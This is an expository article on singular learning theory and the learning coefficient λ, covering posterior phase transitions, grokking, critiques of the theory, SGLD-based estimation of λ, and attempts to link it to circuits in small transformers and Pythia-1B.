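This approximation leaves out the term −(m − 1) log log n, which comes from the multiplicity, and a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. The remainder includes the constant c and the prior probability of settings near the solution. The width of the valley, which λ does not measure, affects this remainder. Both omitted terms become negligible beside the terms in the formula as n goes to infinity, but they may matter for a finite data set.

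The difference between two solutions' free energies is the log of the posterior odds of one over the other.

### Two worked cases

Suppose two solutions have the same loss and their λ values differ by 0.5. The log of the posterior odds in favour of the simpler solution is then 0.5 × log n, so the odds are the square root of n. With 10,000 training examples, those odds are 100 to 1.

This preference is weaker than it looks. If the neglected terms favoured the other solution by 5, they would multiply its odds by about 150 and reverse the result. The preference also grows slowly, reaching only 1,000 to 1 at a million examples.

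Suppose a heuristic has an excess loss of 0.01 and a λ of 10, while the rule that defines the task has no excess loss and a λ of 40.

| Training examples n | Heuristic: 0.01n + 10 log n | Rule: 40 log n | Posterior favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 79 | 276 | the heuristic |
| 10,000 | 192 | 368 | the heuristic |
| 31,000 | 413 | 414 | neither by much |
| 100,000 | 1,115 | 461 | the rule |

The heuristic has the advantage while data are scarce, because its lower complexity counts 30 log n in its favour and its errors count only 0.01n against it. But n grows much faster than log n, and the two terms are equal near n = 31,000. The posterior switches abruptly around that point. At 30,000 examples it favours the heuristic by about 10,000 to 1, and at 32,000 it favours the rule by more than 6,000 to 1. Such a shift of posterior weight from one kind of solution to another is a phase transition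 in the theory's sense. The neglected terms matter much less here than in the equal-loss case, because a difference of 5 in those terms would move the switch by only about 550 examples.

### What this implies for heuristics

The excess loss of a heuristic depends on how often the training data contradict it. If strings like `))((` are added to the bracket task until they make up one string in a hundred, and a network that counts has one extra unit of loss on each, its excess loss is 0.01, as in the example above. If they make up only one string in a thousand, the excess loss is 0.001 and the switch moves from about 31,000 examples to about 386,000, so the heuristic stays in favour for more than twelve times as long.

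Li and colleagues removed these strings, so counting had no excess loss. More data of the same kind would not change this, and the posterior would keep favouring whichever solution had the lower λ. A heuristic should therefore be learned before the rule if it is simpler, and persist indefinitely if the data never contradict it. If the rule has the lower λ, there is no reason to expect a heuristic stage.

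Simplicity here depends on the network, since the same function can have a high λ in one architecture and a low λ in another. The theory is therefore consistent with the bracket study, where depth changed which solution was learned. The differences between random seeds are harder to explain. With 200,000 training strings, a gap of 0.5 in λ would give odds of about 450 to 1, so nearly every run with the same settings should reach the same solution, but the seed alone often made a clear difference. Perhaps the two solutions are closer in free energy than that, or perhaps training doesn't sample from the posterior.

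A low λ also leads to good predictions on new data from the same source as the training set. Levine explains that the expected error of Bayesian predictions on such data is about λ/n. With 10,000 examples, that is 0.001 for a λ of 10 and 0.004 for a λ of 40. The theorem does not cover data from other sources, so it does not guarantee how a bracket network will treat `))((`.

### Gradient descent and the posterior in a toy model

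In the free energy formula, n is the number of training examples, not training steps. The bracket networks trained on the same 200,000 strings in each pass, so n and the posterior were the same on the fifth pass as on the first. Strictly, the theory gives one posterior for each data set and doesn't describe how a network changes during training. Researchers who use it to explain those changes are treating training time as a rough substitute for n.

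Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the comparison on a network small enough for exact calculation. Its input is six numbers, only one of them non-zero at a time. The network compresses them into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original six. The compression assigns each of the six inputs an arrow in the plane, and the solutions are different arrangements of these arrows. In one, five arrows form a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. In another, all six form a hexagon. The hexagon fits the data better, but its λ is 8.5, while the pentagon's is 7, because handling the sixth input fixes three parameters that the pentagon leaves free, and each fixed parameter adds one half to λ.

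The theory worked well for the posterior. The free energy formula predicted a switch from pentagon to hexagon near n = 600, and when Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior at different values of n, they found the switch between 600 and 700. They caution against reading much into the comparison below n = 400, where neither the formula nor their method of classifying samples is reliable.

Gradient descent never made that switch. The two solutions may be too far apart in parameter space, or separated by high-loss settings that small steps can't easily cross. Gradient descent did share the same set of solutions with the posterior. Its runs paused on plateaus at the same kinds of arrangement, and each drop in loss came with a rise in the estimated λ, a pattern Chen and colleagues call "opposing staircases".

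On this evidence they proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that whenever a training run moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same switch at some sample size. The posterior can also make a switch that training does not, as with the pentagon and hexagon. Their analysis supported the hypothesis for most of the moves they saw and was inconclusive for two. They also started many runs from a high-loss arrangement to make the moves easy to observe, so it is unclear how typical the sequence is.

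The definition of λ assumes a minimum of the loss, but Levine points out that a training plateau can be a saddle point, from which the loss can still fall in some direction. Nobody has settled what should replace λ at saddle points.

Gradient descent can also learn simple things first for reasons that don't involve the posterior. Levine describes a result by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli on networks made only of matrix multiplications. In such a network, trained from a small and suitably aligned starting point, the strength a of each learned pattern follows

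τ × (rate of change of a) = 2a(s − a),

where s is the strength of that pattern in the data and τ sets the time scale. If two patterns start at a = 0.001, one with s = 0.5 takes almost twice as long to reach half its final strength as one with s = 1. The loss falls in steps, with the strongest patterns first. A heuristic that matches the strongest correlations in the data could form early for this reason alone, so its early appearance isn't enough to show that λ was responsible.

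### A solution that appears and then vanishes

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) applied the argument to a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. Each training sequence holds 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a list of eight numbers and y is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The network has to predict each y from its x and the pairs before it. The weights stay the same within a sequence and come from a fixed collection of M sets.

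Two methods do well at this. Ridge regression, a standard statistical technique, estimates the weights from the earlier pairs and works for weights that never appeared in training. The other method stores all M sets of weights and averages them, giving more influence to sets that fit the earlier pairs better. It is more accurate on the training distribution for any finite M, but it fails on new weights.

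Networks trained with M up to 128 ended close to the memorizing method, and those with M of 362 or more ended close to ridge regression. For M between 16 and 128, error on new weights first fell towards the level of ridge regression, then rose again as the network moved towards the memorizing method. A researcher with only the final checkpoint would not have known that the network had once been close to ridge regression.

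Carroll and colleagues explain this as a trade-off like the one between the heuristic and the rule in the table above. They give the condition for the switch as

log(n)/n = (difference in loss) / (difference in λ).

With a loss difference of 0.01 and a λ difference of 30, it gives the same 31,000. When M is small, memorizing has both the lower loss and the lower λ, so the model should learn it directly. As M grows, memorizing needs more precise parameters and gains less accuracy, so the model should learn ridge regression first and keep it for longer.

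Their estimates of λ partly support this. The λ of the memorizing networks rose with M and passed that of ridge regression at about the point where the detour began. But it unexpectedly stopped rising above M = 32, which may mean that those networks only partly implemented the memorizing method. The larger problem is that the formula predicts ridge regression should always give way to memorizing eventually, since memorizing is slightly more accurate for every finite M. Yet networks with M of 362 or more never left ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues list limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to keep learning, and a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian learning as possible reasons, but reach no firm conclusion.

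This experiment also shows that the simple solution can be the desirable one. The model first learned a method that generalized to new weights, and further training replaced it with one tied to the training set.

### What gradient descent can reach

If gradient descent differs from the posterior because some solutions are hard to reach, a correction might be possible. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) attempts one by treating late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which a particle wanders at random but keeps running into dead ends.

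In ordinary random motion, the typical distance from the start grows as the square root of time, so going twice as far takes four times as long. Networks late in training move more slowly than that. In Hennick and De Baerdemacker's model, the distance grows as

t^(s/2λ),

where s measures how much of the surrounding space the process can reach as time passes and is at most λ. For a language model with a million parameters, they estimated λ at 32 and s at about 21, which makes the exponent about 0.33. Going twice as far then takes about eight times as long. They obtained s by fitting this same curve to the measured distances, so the close fit supports the general shape of the curve more than it does the proposed role of λ.

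They use this model to derive where gradient descent should settle, which is a distorted version of the posterior that gives extra weight to solutions that are easy to reach. To test this, they trained many identical small networks to separate two interlocking crescents of points, clustered the solutions, and compared them with samples from an approximate posterior. Gradient descent landed in one cluster more often than expected from the posterior, and correcting for how easy solutions are to reach removed nearly all of the difference.

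However, the correction has an adjustable length scale, and its value was chosen by how well the predicted distribution matched the training runs. The agreement would be more convincing if the value had been fixed on one task and tested on another. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent that has settled into a steady state, so it does not cover adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which adjust the step size separately for each parameter. Because the theory describes where training finally settles, it is of little help in studying heuristics that form early in a run.

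### Grokking

Grokking is a long delay between fitting the training data and generalizing to new data. The usual example is modular addition, or addition on a clock face. A network learns the right answer for every pair of numbers in its training set, performs badly on other pairs for a long time, and then abruptly improves on them. The memorized table of answers is a heuristic in the sense used here, and the network eventually stops using it even though it gives the right answer for every training example.

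Carroll and colleagues describe a trade-off in which complexity rises as loss falls. They note that this doesn't account for grokking, where the later solution is the simpler one. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) resolve this by separating which solution the posterior favours from when the network reaches it. The memorizing and generalizing solutions both have almost no training loss, so the posterior should favour the one with lower λ, which they argue is the generalizing one. The timing depends on gradient descent, and they don't claim that λ explains it.

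They trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 53 with 100 different seeds and estimated λ from the training data alone. The estimate rose to a peak and then declined. During the decline, accuracy on unseen pairs climbed sharply, while training accuracy did not change. This is the pattern expected when a network moves from a complex solution to a simpler one, and the training loss would not have revealed it. A standard measure of average curvature followed λ through the transition but then rose while λ kept falling, so λ was not just measuring the curvature of the loss.

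Cullen and colleagues' measured curves support the claim that the generalizing solution has the lower λ, but their exact formulas do not. With p as the modulus and K as the number of hidden neurons, the formulas put λ at no more than pK/2 for the memorizing solution and at K(3p − 1)/2 for the generalizing one. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, this gives at most about 27,000 for memorizing and about 81,000 for generalizing. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the memorizing formula treats the first layer as frozen. Cullen and colleagues also describe the generalizing formula as a reference value that a trained network can fall below if it effectively uses fewer distinct neurons.

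Regularization may explain grokking without singular learning theory. Weight decay in effect adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. If memorizing takes larger weights than generalizing, gradient descent can keep lowering the total by moving towards the general solution long after the training answers are all correct. Cullen and colleagues cite work by Liu, Michaud and Tegmark that links grokking to the size of the weights, and they used weight decay in their main experiment, so we can't tell from the fall in λ which explanation is right.

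The explanations are compatible, though. A penalty of this kind raises the nL term for the solution with larger weights, and λ log n is added to that term. Weight decay alone doesn't explain why one solution needs smaller weights than another, and its varying effect in the bracket study suggests that the reason depends on the architecture. To explain the delay, Cullen and colleagues point to accounts in which a network first fits the data using its nearly unchanged initial features and only later learns features suited to the task. Those accounts concern the speed of gradient descent and don't rely on the posterior.

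### Does low λ mean simple?

The best-known general criticism is *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023). Skalse accepts Watanabe's theorems and expects the theory to be useful for studying phase transitions and training dynamics, but argues that it doesn't explain why neural networks generalize. Networks can represent many functions that fit the training data and fail elsewhere, yet they tend to find ones that work. Skalse thinks this must be because they favour functions that are simple in an ordinary sense, such as those with a short description, and that λ measures something else.

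Reparameterizing a model can lower its λ without making its functions any simpler. For example, a model with one parameter u and loss u² has a λ of 1/2. Replacing u with v³ leaves the set of functions the model can represent unchanged, but the loss becomes v⁶ and λ drops to 1/6. Skalse used the same kind of reparameterization to construct a 15-parameter model of polynomials in which a more complicated polynomial has a lower λ than a simpler one. This model meets all the assumptions of the theory but would generalize badly.

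He adds that the theory describes learning in the limit of unlimited data, where classical results already guarantee that any reasonable learning method generalizes well, and that success with limited data is what needs explaining.

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne and a co-author of several of the papers discussed here, replied in the comments that the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalize at all. He agrees that it doesn't explain why neural networks in particular generalize on natural data, and that some popular accounts had given readers the wrong impression. He sees its present value in understanding phase transitions and how structure forms, and has often said that it is "not yet a theory of deep learning". He thinks experiments should determine whether the formula is adequate for limited data, and cites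 the toy-model result at a few hundred examples.

Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, a research organization that applies the theory to neural networks, argued that the polynomial example is unrepresentative because its redundant directions are the same everywhere in parameter space, whereas those of a neural network depend on the function it computes. For example, if a network approximates a curve with straight segments and two neighbouring segments line up, the joint between them can slide along the line without changing the function. This creates a redundant direction that a more jagged curve would not have. Simpler functions would then tend to have lower λ. Skalse answered that this is probably true of neural networks, but that it comes from how they turn parameters into functions and doesn't follow from the theory.

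*A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* objects that λ already depends on how parameters map to predictions, so the theory doesn't ignore that map. Foré also thinks that λ/n is a satisfying answer for Bayesian learning, and that deep learning researchers want an answer to a different question. This is right, but a formula that works for any map can't by itself explain what is special about the map that neural networks use, which was Skalse's point.

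Because of this dispute, someone tracing a heuristic has to measure λ in the network concerned. They can't safely infer that counting has a lower λ than nesting just because counting seems like the simpler idea.

### Too many parameters for the formula

Dmitry Vaintrob raises a different objection in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He accepts the Bayesian picture but questions whether the free energy formula applies to networks of realistic size. He grants that the formula is exact once n is large enough, but argues that the n required can be astronomically large for a model with many parameters.

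Part of the trouble is that a small change to the loss can remove a singularity. For example, adding 0.01u² to the loss u⁴ changes λ from 1/4 to 1/2, because the added term dominates very close to zero. But u⁴ dominates wherever the loss is well above 0.0001, and a posterior based on n examples depends mainly on settings whose excess loss is around 1/n. With far fewer than 10,000 examples, the posterior therefore behaves as if λ were still about 1/4. Real networks only approximate the functions they learn, so their losses are likely to contain small extra terms like this, and the theoretical λ may apply only with more data than any real data set contains.

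Vaintrob's main example is again modular addition. He cites an analysis in which, to a first approximation, each neuron's weights are drawn independently from a common distribution. Experiments confirmed the analysis's predictions. The free energy then depends on the number of neurons and the shape of that distribution, not on the region around any one singular solution. This conflicts with treating grokking as a move between two basins, each with its own λ. The networks of Cullen and colleagues have about 163,000 parameters, while addition modulo 53 has 2,809 possible pairs, so their experiment is far from the limit in which the formula is exact.

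Vaintrob nonetheless values the measurements from this research. An estimate of λ measures how much the loss rises, on average, when the parameters vary near a solution, and that quantity exists whether or not the formula holds. He and Nina Panickssery found that it distinguished memorizing networks from generalizing ones on modular addition.

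## Measuring the learning coefficient across checkpoints

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a transformer. The algorithm in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) always finds the exact value when the loss is a polynomial in two parameters, but even the smallest bracket network has about 53,000 parameters. Researchers instead estimate λ by randomly moving a checkpoint's parameters and recording how much the loss rises. They can do this at every checkpoint without knowing what the network is learning, so a curve of λ over training might show that something has formed even if nobody has thought of a test for it yet.

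### The estimator

In *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), Lau, Furman and colleagues introduced the standard method. If w* is the checkpoint's list of parameters, the method samples other settings w near it with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖²).

The first term favours settings with a low loss on the n training examples, and the second penalizes distance from the checkpoint. The estimate of λ is the average rise in loss over the samples, multiplied by nβ:

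λ̂ = nβ × (average of L(w) − L(w*)).

This recovers λ because, in the simplest form of the volume law, the volume of settings with excess loss below ε is proportional to ε^λ. The density of settings at excess loss ε is therefore proportional to ε^(λ−1). Weighting that density by exp(−nβε) gives a distribution with mean λ/(nβ), and multiplying the mean by nβ gives λ. The average excess loss is 1/(2nβ) for the loss u² and 1/(4nβ) for u⁴, so the estimates are 1/2 and 1/4.

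The number β is an inverse temperature, so a lower β lets the samples reach settings with a higher loss. Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log n because n times the average rise in loss is λ/β, which then equals λ log n, the complexity term in the free energy. With 10,000 examples, nβ is about 1,086. If the checkpoint has a loss of 0.010 and the samples average 0.030, the estimate of λ is 0.02 × 1,086, or about 22.

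To draw the samples, they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It starts at the checkpoint and repeats the update

w_new = w − (η/2) × [nβ × gradient + γ(w − w*)] + √η × noise,

where the noise is an independent standard normal number for each parameter. This is gradient descent with two additions, a spring that pulls the parameters back towards the checkpoint and a random kick that keeps them from settling. The gradient comes from a small batch of examples, so each step costs about as much as a training step. After a chain of such steps, the researcher discards the early ones, averages the loss over the rest and applies the formula. The same samples can also serve to estimate the influence of individual training examples.

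### Four settings and how they go wrong

The temperature and the localization strength γ define the quantity to estimate, and the step size η and the chain length determine whether the sampler estimates it accurately.

| Setting | Set too low | Set too high |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse temperature β | The estimate follows how steep the valley is, not how many directions the data constrain | The steepest directions force tiny steps, and the chain explores the others very slowly |
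| Localization γ | The chain wanders off and may find a lower loss, which makes the estimate negative | The samples reflect the distance penalty and hardly depend on the loss |
| Step size η | The chain has not spread out by the time it ends, and the estimate is too low | The chain becomes unstable, and the estimate is too high or overflows |
| Chain length | The estimate is too low, for the same reason as with small steps | Mostly wasted computing time, though a long chain has more chances to drift to a lower loss |

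Temperature and localization work together, as a simple case shows. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), Ji, Wang and Sun give the exact value of the estimate when the loss is a parabola with curvature μᵢ along each direction i:

λ̂ = ½ Σ nβμᵢ / (nβμᵢ + γ).

With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 10, a direction with curvature 1 contributes 0.495, close to the theoretical value of 1/2 for a constrained direction. A direction with curvature 0.001 contributes only 0.045, although its theoretical value is also 1/2. If γ is 1,000, the two contributions fall to 0.25 and 0.0005. Different settings can therefore give very different values for the same checkpoint, and a curve over training means little unless the settings stay fixed.

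Lau and colleagues recommend a γ between 1 and 10 when a chain misbehaves, and a plot of the loss along the chain as the main check. The loss should climb and then level off. Even a slow upward slope at the end can mean that the estimate is much too low. To choose the step size, they borrow an "acceptance probability" from an older sampling method that uses it to reject inaccurate steps. They compute it for a fraction of the steps, without rejecting any, and aim for an average of 0.90 to 0.95. A lower value is a symptom of numerical error and calls for smaller steps. (Their written advice has the direction reversed, apparently by mistake.)

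λ can't be negative, so a negative estimate is clearly wrong. This can happen when the checkpoint isn't near a minimum, because the sampler then continues the training and lowers the loss. The problem recurs when estimating λ over the course of training, because most checkpoints come from the middle of a run, when the loss is still falling.

### Checking the estimates against known values

Mathematicians have worked out λ for one realistic family of networks, deep linear networks, which consist only of matrix multiplications. Miki Aoyagi derived the general formula. Lau and colleagues randomly generated many of these networks, with up to 100 million parameters, and their estimates closely matched the formula, even when they first had to find the minimum by ordinary training.

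They also trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with various settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each gave a lower λ and higher test accuracy, although the training loss reached zero in most runs. No exact values exist for this network, so Lau and colleagues compared the estimates only with one another.

The accuracy on linear networks is somewhat puzzling. In *From Global to Local* (2025), Hitchcock and Hoogland find that existing proofs that SGLD samples from the right distribution rely on the gradient not growing too quickly with distance in parameter space. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows too fast for these proofs when N is at least two. Earlier mathematicians had proved that such growth makes a related sampler diverge. Hitchcock and Hoogland describe the good local results as an open theoretical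 problem.

They offer a benchmark instead of a proof. It generates linear networks and parameter settings whose λ is known, including settings with different values of λ in the same network, and scores a sampler by how accurately it estimates λ. They tested five samplers on networks with up to about 100 million parameters. The most accurate was a version of SGLD that adjusts each parameter's step size according to the recent size of its gradients.

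The benchmark is useful for choosing a sampler, but the differences between a transformer and a linear network are what make the transformer's λ unknown. *Exact Algebraic Computation* points out that without known values it is hard to tell whether a chain has converged, and that tuning the settings can take a lot of compute.

### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) made the first substantial use of the estimator on language models in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer with about 3 million parameters on part of the Pile, and estimated λ at checkpoints throughout. They then smoothed the curve and used its plateaus, where λ briefly stopped changing, to divide the run into five stages. They looked for changes in the network that might correspond to each stage only after making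 this division.

| Training steps | What changed in the network |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | It learned to predict each token from the one before it |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens and began to use word position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token took shape |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the network got better at using earlier context |
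| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The plateaus thus separated the two halves of the induction circuit, but the stages are too broad to show exactly when either half formed. Hoogland and colleagues also found that the heads that later formed the circuit began reading from and writing to shared directions in the second stage, before any sign of this appeared in the network's attention patterns or outputs.

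They did the same with a transformer of about 50,000 parameters that learned linear regression from examples in its input. It learned to ignore the examples in the first 1,000 steps, then learned to use them by step 40,000. From then until step 320,000, its predictions kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. The estimated λ fell sharply during this last period. Many weights in the network's normalization layers also went to zero during this period, which left other parameters with little effect on the output. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the fall. A falling λ therefore doesn't have to mean that a network is moving to a more general rule, although it did in the grokking experiments.

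The stage boundaries came from λ alone, and training with other seeds gave similar ones. In the regression network, measurements of the Hessian did not show the same clear boundaries. Even so, some of the matches between stages and changes in structure could be coincidence, because the stages are long, a network changes in many ways during training, and the researchers chose which changes to look for. Hoogland and colleagues call the two networks case studies. They say that a causal link between λ and the changes in structure has not yet been established, and that they expect only large changes to be visible in the λ curve.

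### One attention head at a time

A single λ for the whole network can't show where a change took place. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) narrows the measurement in two ways, using the same kind of two-layer language model. The weight-refined LLC samples the parameters of one component, such as an attention head, and holds the others fixed. The data-refined LLC computes the loss on a chosen kind of data instead of the full training distribution.

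The weight-refined curves of the different heads looked alike at first, then separated. A clustering algorithm applied to the curves sorted the heads into the same types as an analysis of their behaviour did, such as previous-token heads and induction heads. In the second layer, the heads with the lowest values followed simple procedures like induction or matching brackets. Those with higher values tended to have memorized more "multigrams", which are common token sequences that may contain gaps.

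The two induction heads ended training with almost identical learning coefficients on the Pile, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on computer code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialized in patterns common in code. To test this, they ablated each head and looked at the tokens whose predictions worsened most. As predicted, the examples for the head with the higher coefficient on code involved more punctuation and syntax.

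The most interesting result for tracing origins is a previously undescribed circuit. Wang and colleagues asked what happened to simple multigrams when the two-layer network began to learn complicated ones. They trained a one-layer transformer, which can learn only simple multigrams, and measured the data-refined LLC of the two-layer network's heads on text generated by the one-layer model. From about the third stage on, the values fell relative to those on ordinary text. The drop was especially large for the multigram heads in the first layer, which was surprising because ablations indicated that these heads still helped to predict multigrams.

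Wang and colleagues suspected that the first-layer heads had stopped predicting some simple multigrams and begun to supply information to the second layer. One second-layer head specialized in predicting closing brackets and quotation marks. Ablating one first-layer head at the end of training damaged the same predictions, whereas ablating it at step 8,500 damaged different ones. They then disrupted only the information that the first-layer multigram heads passed to the bracket head. This raised the loss when quotation marks were nested inside parentheses, starting at about the predicted time. It made little difference for a single pair of parentheses by the end of training.

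Here the LLC curves suggested which heads to examine and roughly when they had changed, while the ablations showed what the heads were doing. Wang and colleagues do not rely on the absolute values of their estimates because they have no exact values to compare them with, but they think that heads with higher estimates do have a higher λ.

### A circuit found without geometry

The networks in these studies are tiny compared with real language models. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) applied the estimator to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, using the version of SGLD with separate step sizes. This extended the method to larger models but didn't add evidence about what it detects. Ji and colleagues point out that estimates at this scale had covered either whole models or components whose roles nobody had established by other means.

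Ji and colleagues sought to make the missing comparison in Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers with eight attention heads and one MLP each, for a total of 144 components. The task was to predict the next closing bracket in correctly nested strings with up to four types of bracket, such as `( [ ] ( ) )`. With several types, a running balance isn't enough, because the right answer also depends on the type of the last unclosed bracket. Pythia-1B's top prediction was the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually legal there. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the right one first in 86% of cases.

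They identified the circuit by intervention alone, before making any geometric measurements. They ablated each component in turn, then restored components to an ablated model until most of its preference for the correct bracket returned. They used further tests to assign roles to 26 components. The first layer encodes the brackets, and the next few layers track which ones are still open. Five later attention heads identify which type of bracket has to close next, and MLPs in the last layers turn this into a prediction.

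To confirm the second step, they deleted the directions in the model's internal state that hold the list of open brackets, and accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Deleting random sets of the same number of directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

If λ reflects the computation a component performs, a component that comes to perform more computation should become both more important under ablation and more tightly constrained in its parameters. Ji and colleagues tested this for all 144 components at all 154 public checkpoints.

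### Why the standard sampler wanders off

Ji and colleagues first had to solve a problem with the sampler, SGLD. The estimate should describe the region around a checkpoint where the model still makes roughly the same predictions. When they ran SGLD with the settings from its reference software library, on five components and the full model at four checkpoints, none of the 48 chains ended in that region.

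The reason is that after s steps, the random noise has moved each parameter by about √(ηs). With η = 0.00001 and 160 steps, that is 0.04, about three times the typical size of a weight. The gradient was weak compared with the noise. A longer chain would not help, because in directions that the data leave free, only the pull back toward the checkpoint limits the spread, and it allows a typical distance of 1/√γ. With γ = 100, this is 0.1 per parameter, even further from the checkpoint. A single attention head in Pythia-1B has about 2 million parameters, and moving all of them that far destroys what the head had learned.

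The weak gradient still had the unwanted effect of fine-tuning the model on the small set of bracket strings until the average loss fell below its starting value. The resulting estimates of λ were negative in at least 21 of 24 cases.

Increasing the spring strength γ doesn't solve this. To keep each parameter within about 5% of the typical weight size, γ would have to be around 700,000. At that strength the gradient hardly affects the samples, so they carry almost no information about the loss. Ji and colleagues conclude that the limits have to be imposed directly.

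They also ran a sweep with a much higher temperature, in which the chains moved even further. For the full model at the final checkpoint, the loss rose from 1.4 to 10.6, about what uniform guessing over the vocabulary would give. Still, a typical component's estimates followed the gradual improvement of a probe for the distance to the last open bracket, with a correlation of 0.46 after adjustment for several general trends. For changes between adjacent checkpoints, the correlation was only 0.02. Estimates of this kind can follow slow trends over a run, but they can't show when a particular change happened.

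This finding raises doubts about earlier work on large models but doesn't refute that work. Ji and colleagues tested particular settings on one model and one task. The small transformers in the earlier studies had far fewer parameters, and Hoogland and colleagues report that their estimates were stable throughout training when the localization was strong enough.

### Measuring inside the valley

Ji and colleagues replaced the sampler with small random displacements of one component at a time, and accepted only those that left the model's predictions and accuracy nearly unchanged. They also changed the loss to the KL divergence, which measures how far the displaced model's predicted probabilities depart from the checkpoint's, rather than how well the displaced model predicts the right bracket. The KL divergence is zero at the checkpoint and can't be negative, so every checkpoint is an exact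 minimum of this loss, even in the middle of training.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes the same change of loss to estimate a different quantity, the volume of the region of parameter space in which the predictions stay within a chosen tolerance. The learning coefficient λ describes how fast that volume shrinks as the tolerance shrinks. The volume method needs no spring to hold samples near the checkpoint, works far from any minimum and requires only a few samples, while an SGLD chain may need many passes through the data. Its result depends on the tolerance, but this may be acceptable for comparing checkpoints.

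Near a checkpoint, the KL divergence is almost exactly a parabola in every direction. Its curvatures are the eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix, and their sum is the Fisher trace. Ji and colleagues computed these eigenvalues for every component and checkpoint, which let them evaluate the LLC formula for a parabola at any temperature.

At a high temperature, the formula is proportional to the Fisher trace, so it measures total curvature. At a very low temperature, it counts the directions whose curvature exceeds a small threshold, which is closer to what λ is supposed to mean. The name of this count, "large-temperature", refers to a large inverse temperature. The count never levelled off. Over much of the range, it roughly quadrupled with every tenfold increase in the inverse temperature, and it grew even faster towards the end. There was no natural gap between constrained and free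 directions, so the result depends on the chosen threshold.

Singular learning theory differs from older measures of curvature by accounting for the loss's deviations from a parabola. At the lowest temperature where Ji and colleagues measured these deviations, they added only about 0.03% to the LLC estimate. The LLC is therefore almost entirely a summary of ordinary curvature at the scale where Pythia-1B's predictions stay intact. This fits Vaintrob's argument that the theoretical λ may become visible only with far more data than any real model has.

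### Changes in curvature and changes in function

For each component, Ji and colleagues correlated the change in a geometric measure between adjacent checkpoints with the change in the effect of ablating that component. They adjusted for the model's overall loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The table gives the median correlation within each group.

| Measure | All 144 components | 26 in the circuit | 118 others |
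|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Low-temperature count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Response to slightly rescaling the component's output | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

(The second and third rows also adjust for the Fisher trace.)

The Fisher trace had a correlation of 0.51 with the ablation effect. The correlation was positive for 97% of the components, and a smaller panel gave the same result on a fresh set of strings. But most of it comes from a trend that the whole model shares. When Ji and colleagues paired each component's Fisher trace with the median ablation effect across all components, instead of its own, the correlation was still 0.50. With the ablation effect of a randomly chosen other component, it was 0.26. Curvature and ablation effects tend to rise and fall together throughout the model, so a rise in one head's curvature is weak evidence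 that this head in particular has taken on a new role.

A head's curvature can change even when the head does not. Ji and colleagues built hybrid models from pairs of checkpoints to find which weights caused the changes in a component's Fisher trace. The component's own weights accounted for about a fifth of the change. The rest came from earlier layers, which supply its input, and later layers, which use its output.

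The low-temperature count has the opposite problem. It is more specific to each component, and its correlation with the median ablation effect is only 0.13. But it hardly followed the circuit's growth, which someone tracing a heuristic would most want it to do. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important mainly by acting more strongly along directions that are already constrained. Suppose a model's output is sθ, where θ is a parameter trained to equal 1 and s is a fixed scale. Setting θ to zero does more damage when s is larger, but λ stays at 1/2 because there is one constrained direction whatever the value of s.

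The simplest measure worked best. Ji and colleagues scaled a component's output up or down slightly and recorded how much the predictions changed. This response had a correlation of 0.97 with ablation, which is less surprising given that ablation is the same intervention at full strength. Still, the Fisher trace added almost nothing once they accounted for this response, so a researcher who has already chosen a component and a task may as well test the component directly.

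Another problem is that the eight attention heads in the first layer are partly redundant, so removing all of them together does much more damage than the separate removals would suggest. The sum of their Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.71 with the sum of the separate effects, but only 0.03 with the effect of removing them together.

### From synthetic brackets to natural text

Ji and colleagues also tested whether the components with the highest LLC at the final checkpoint had the largest ablation effects. They estimated the LLC with a sampler that stayed close to the checkpoint and passed their convergence checks. The rank correlation between the estimates and the ablation effects was 0.64 on the synthetic bracket strings. On brackets in natural text it was 0.16, and among the attention heads alone it was slightly negative.

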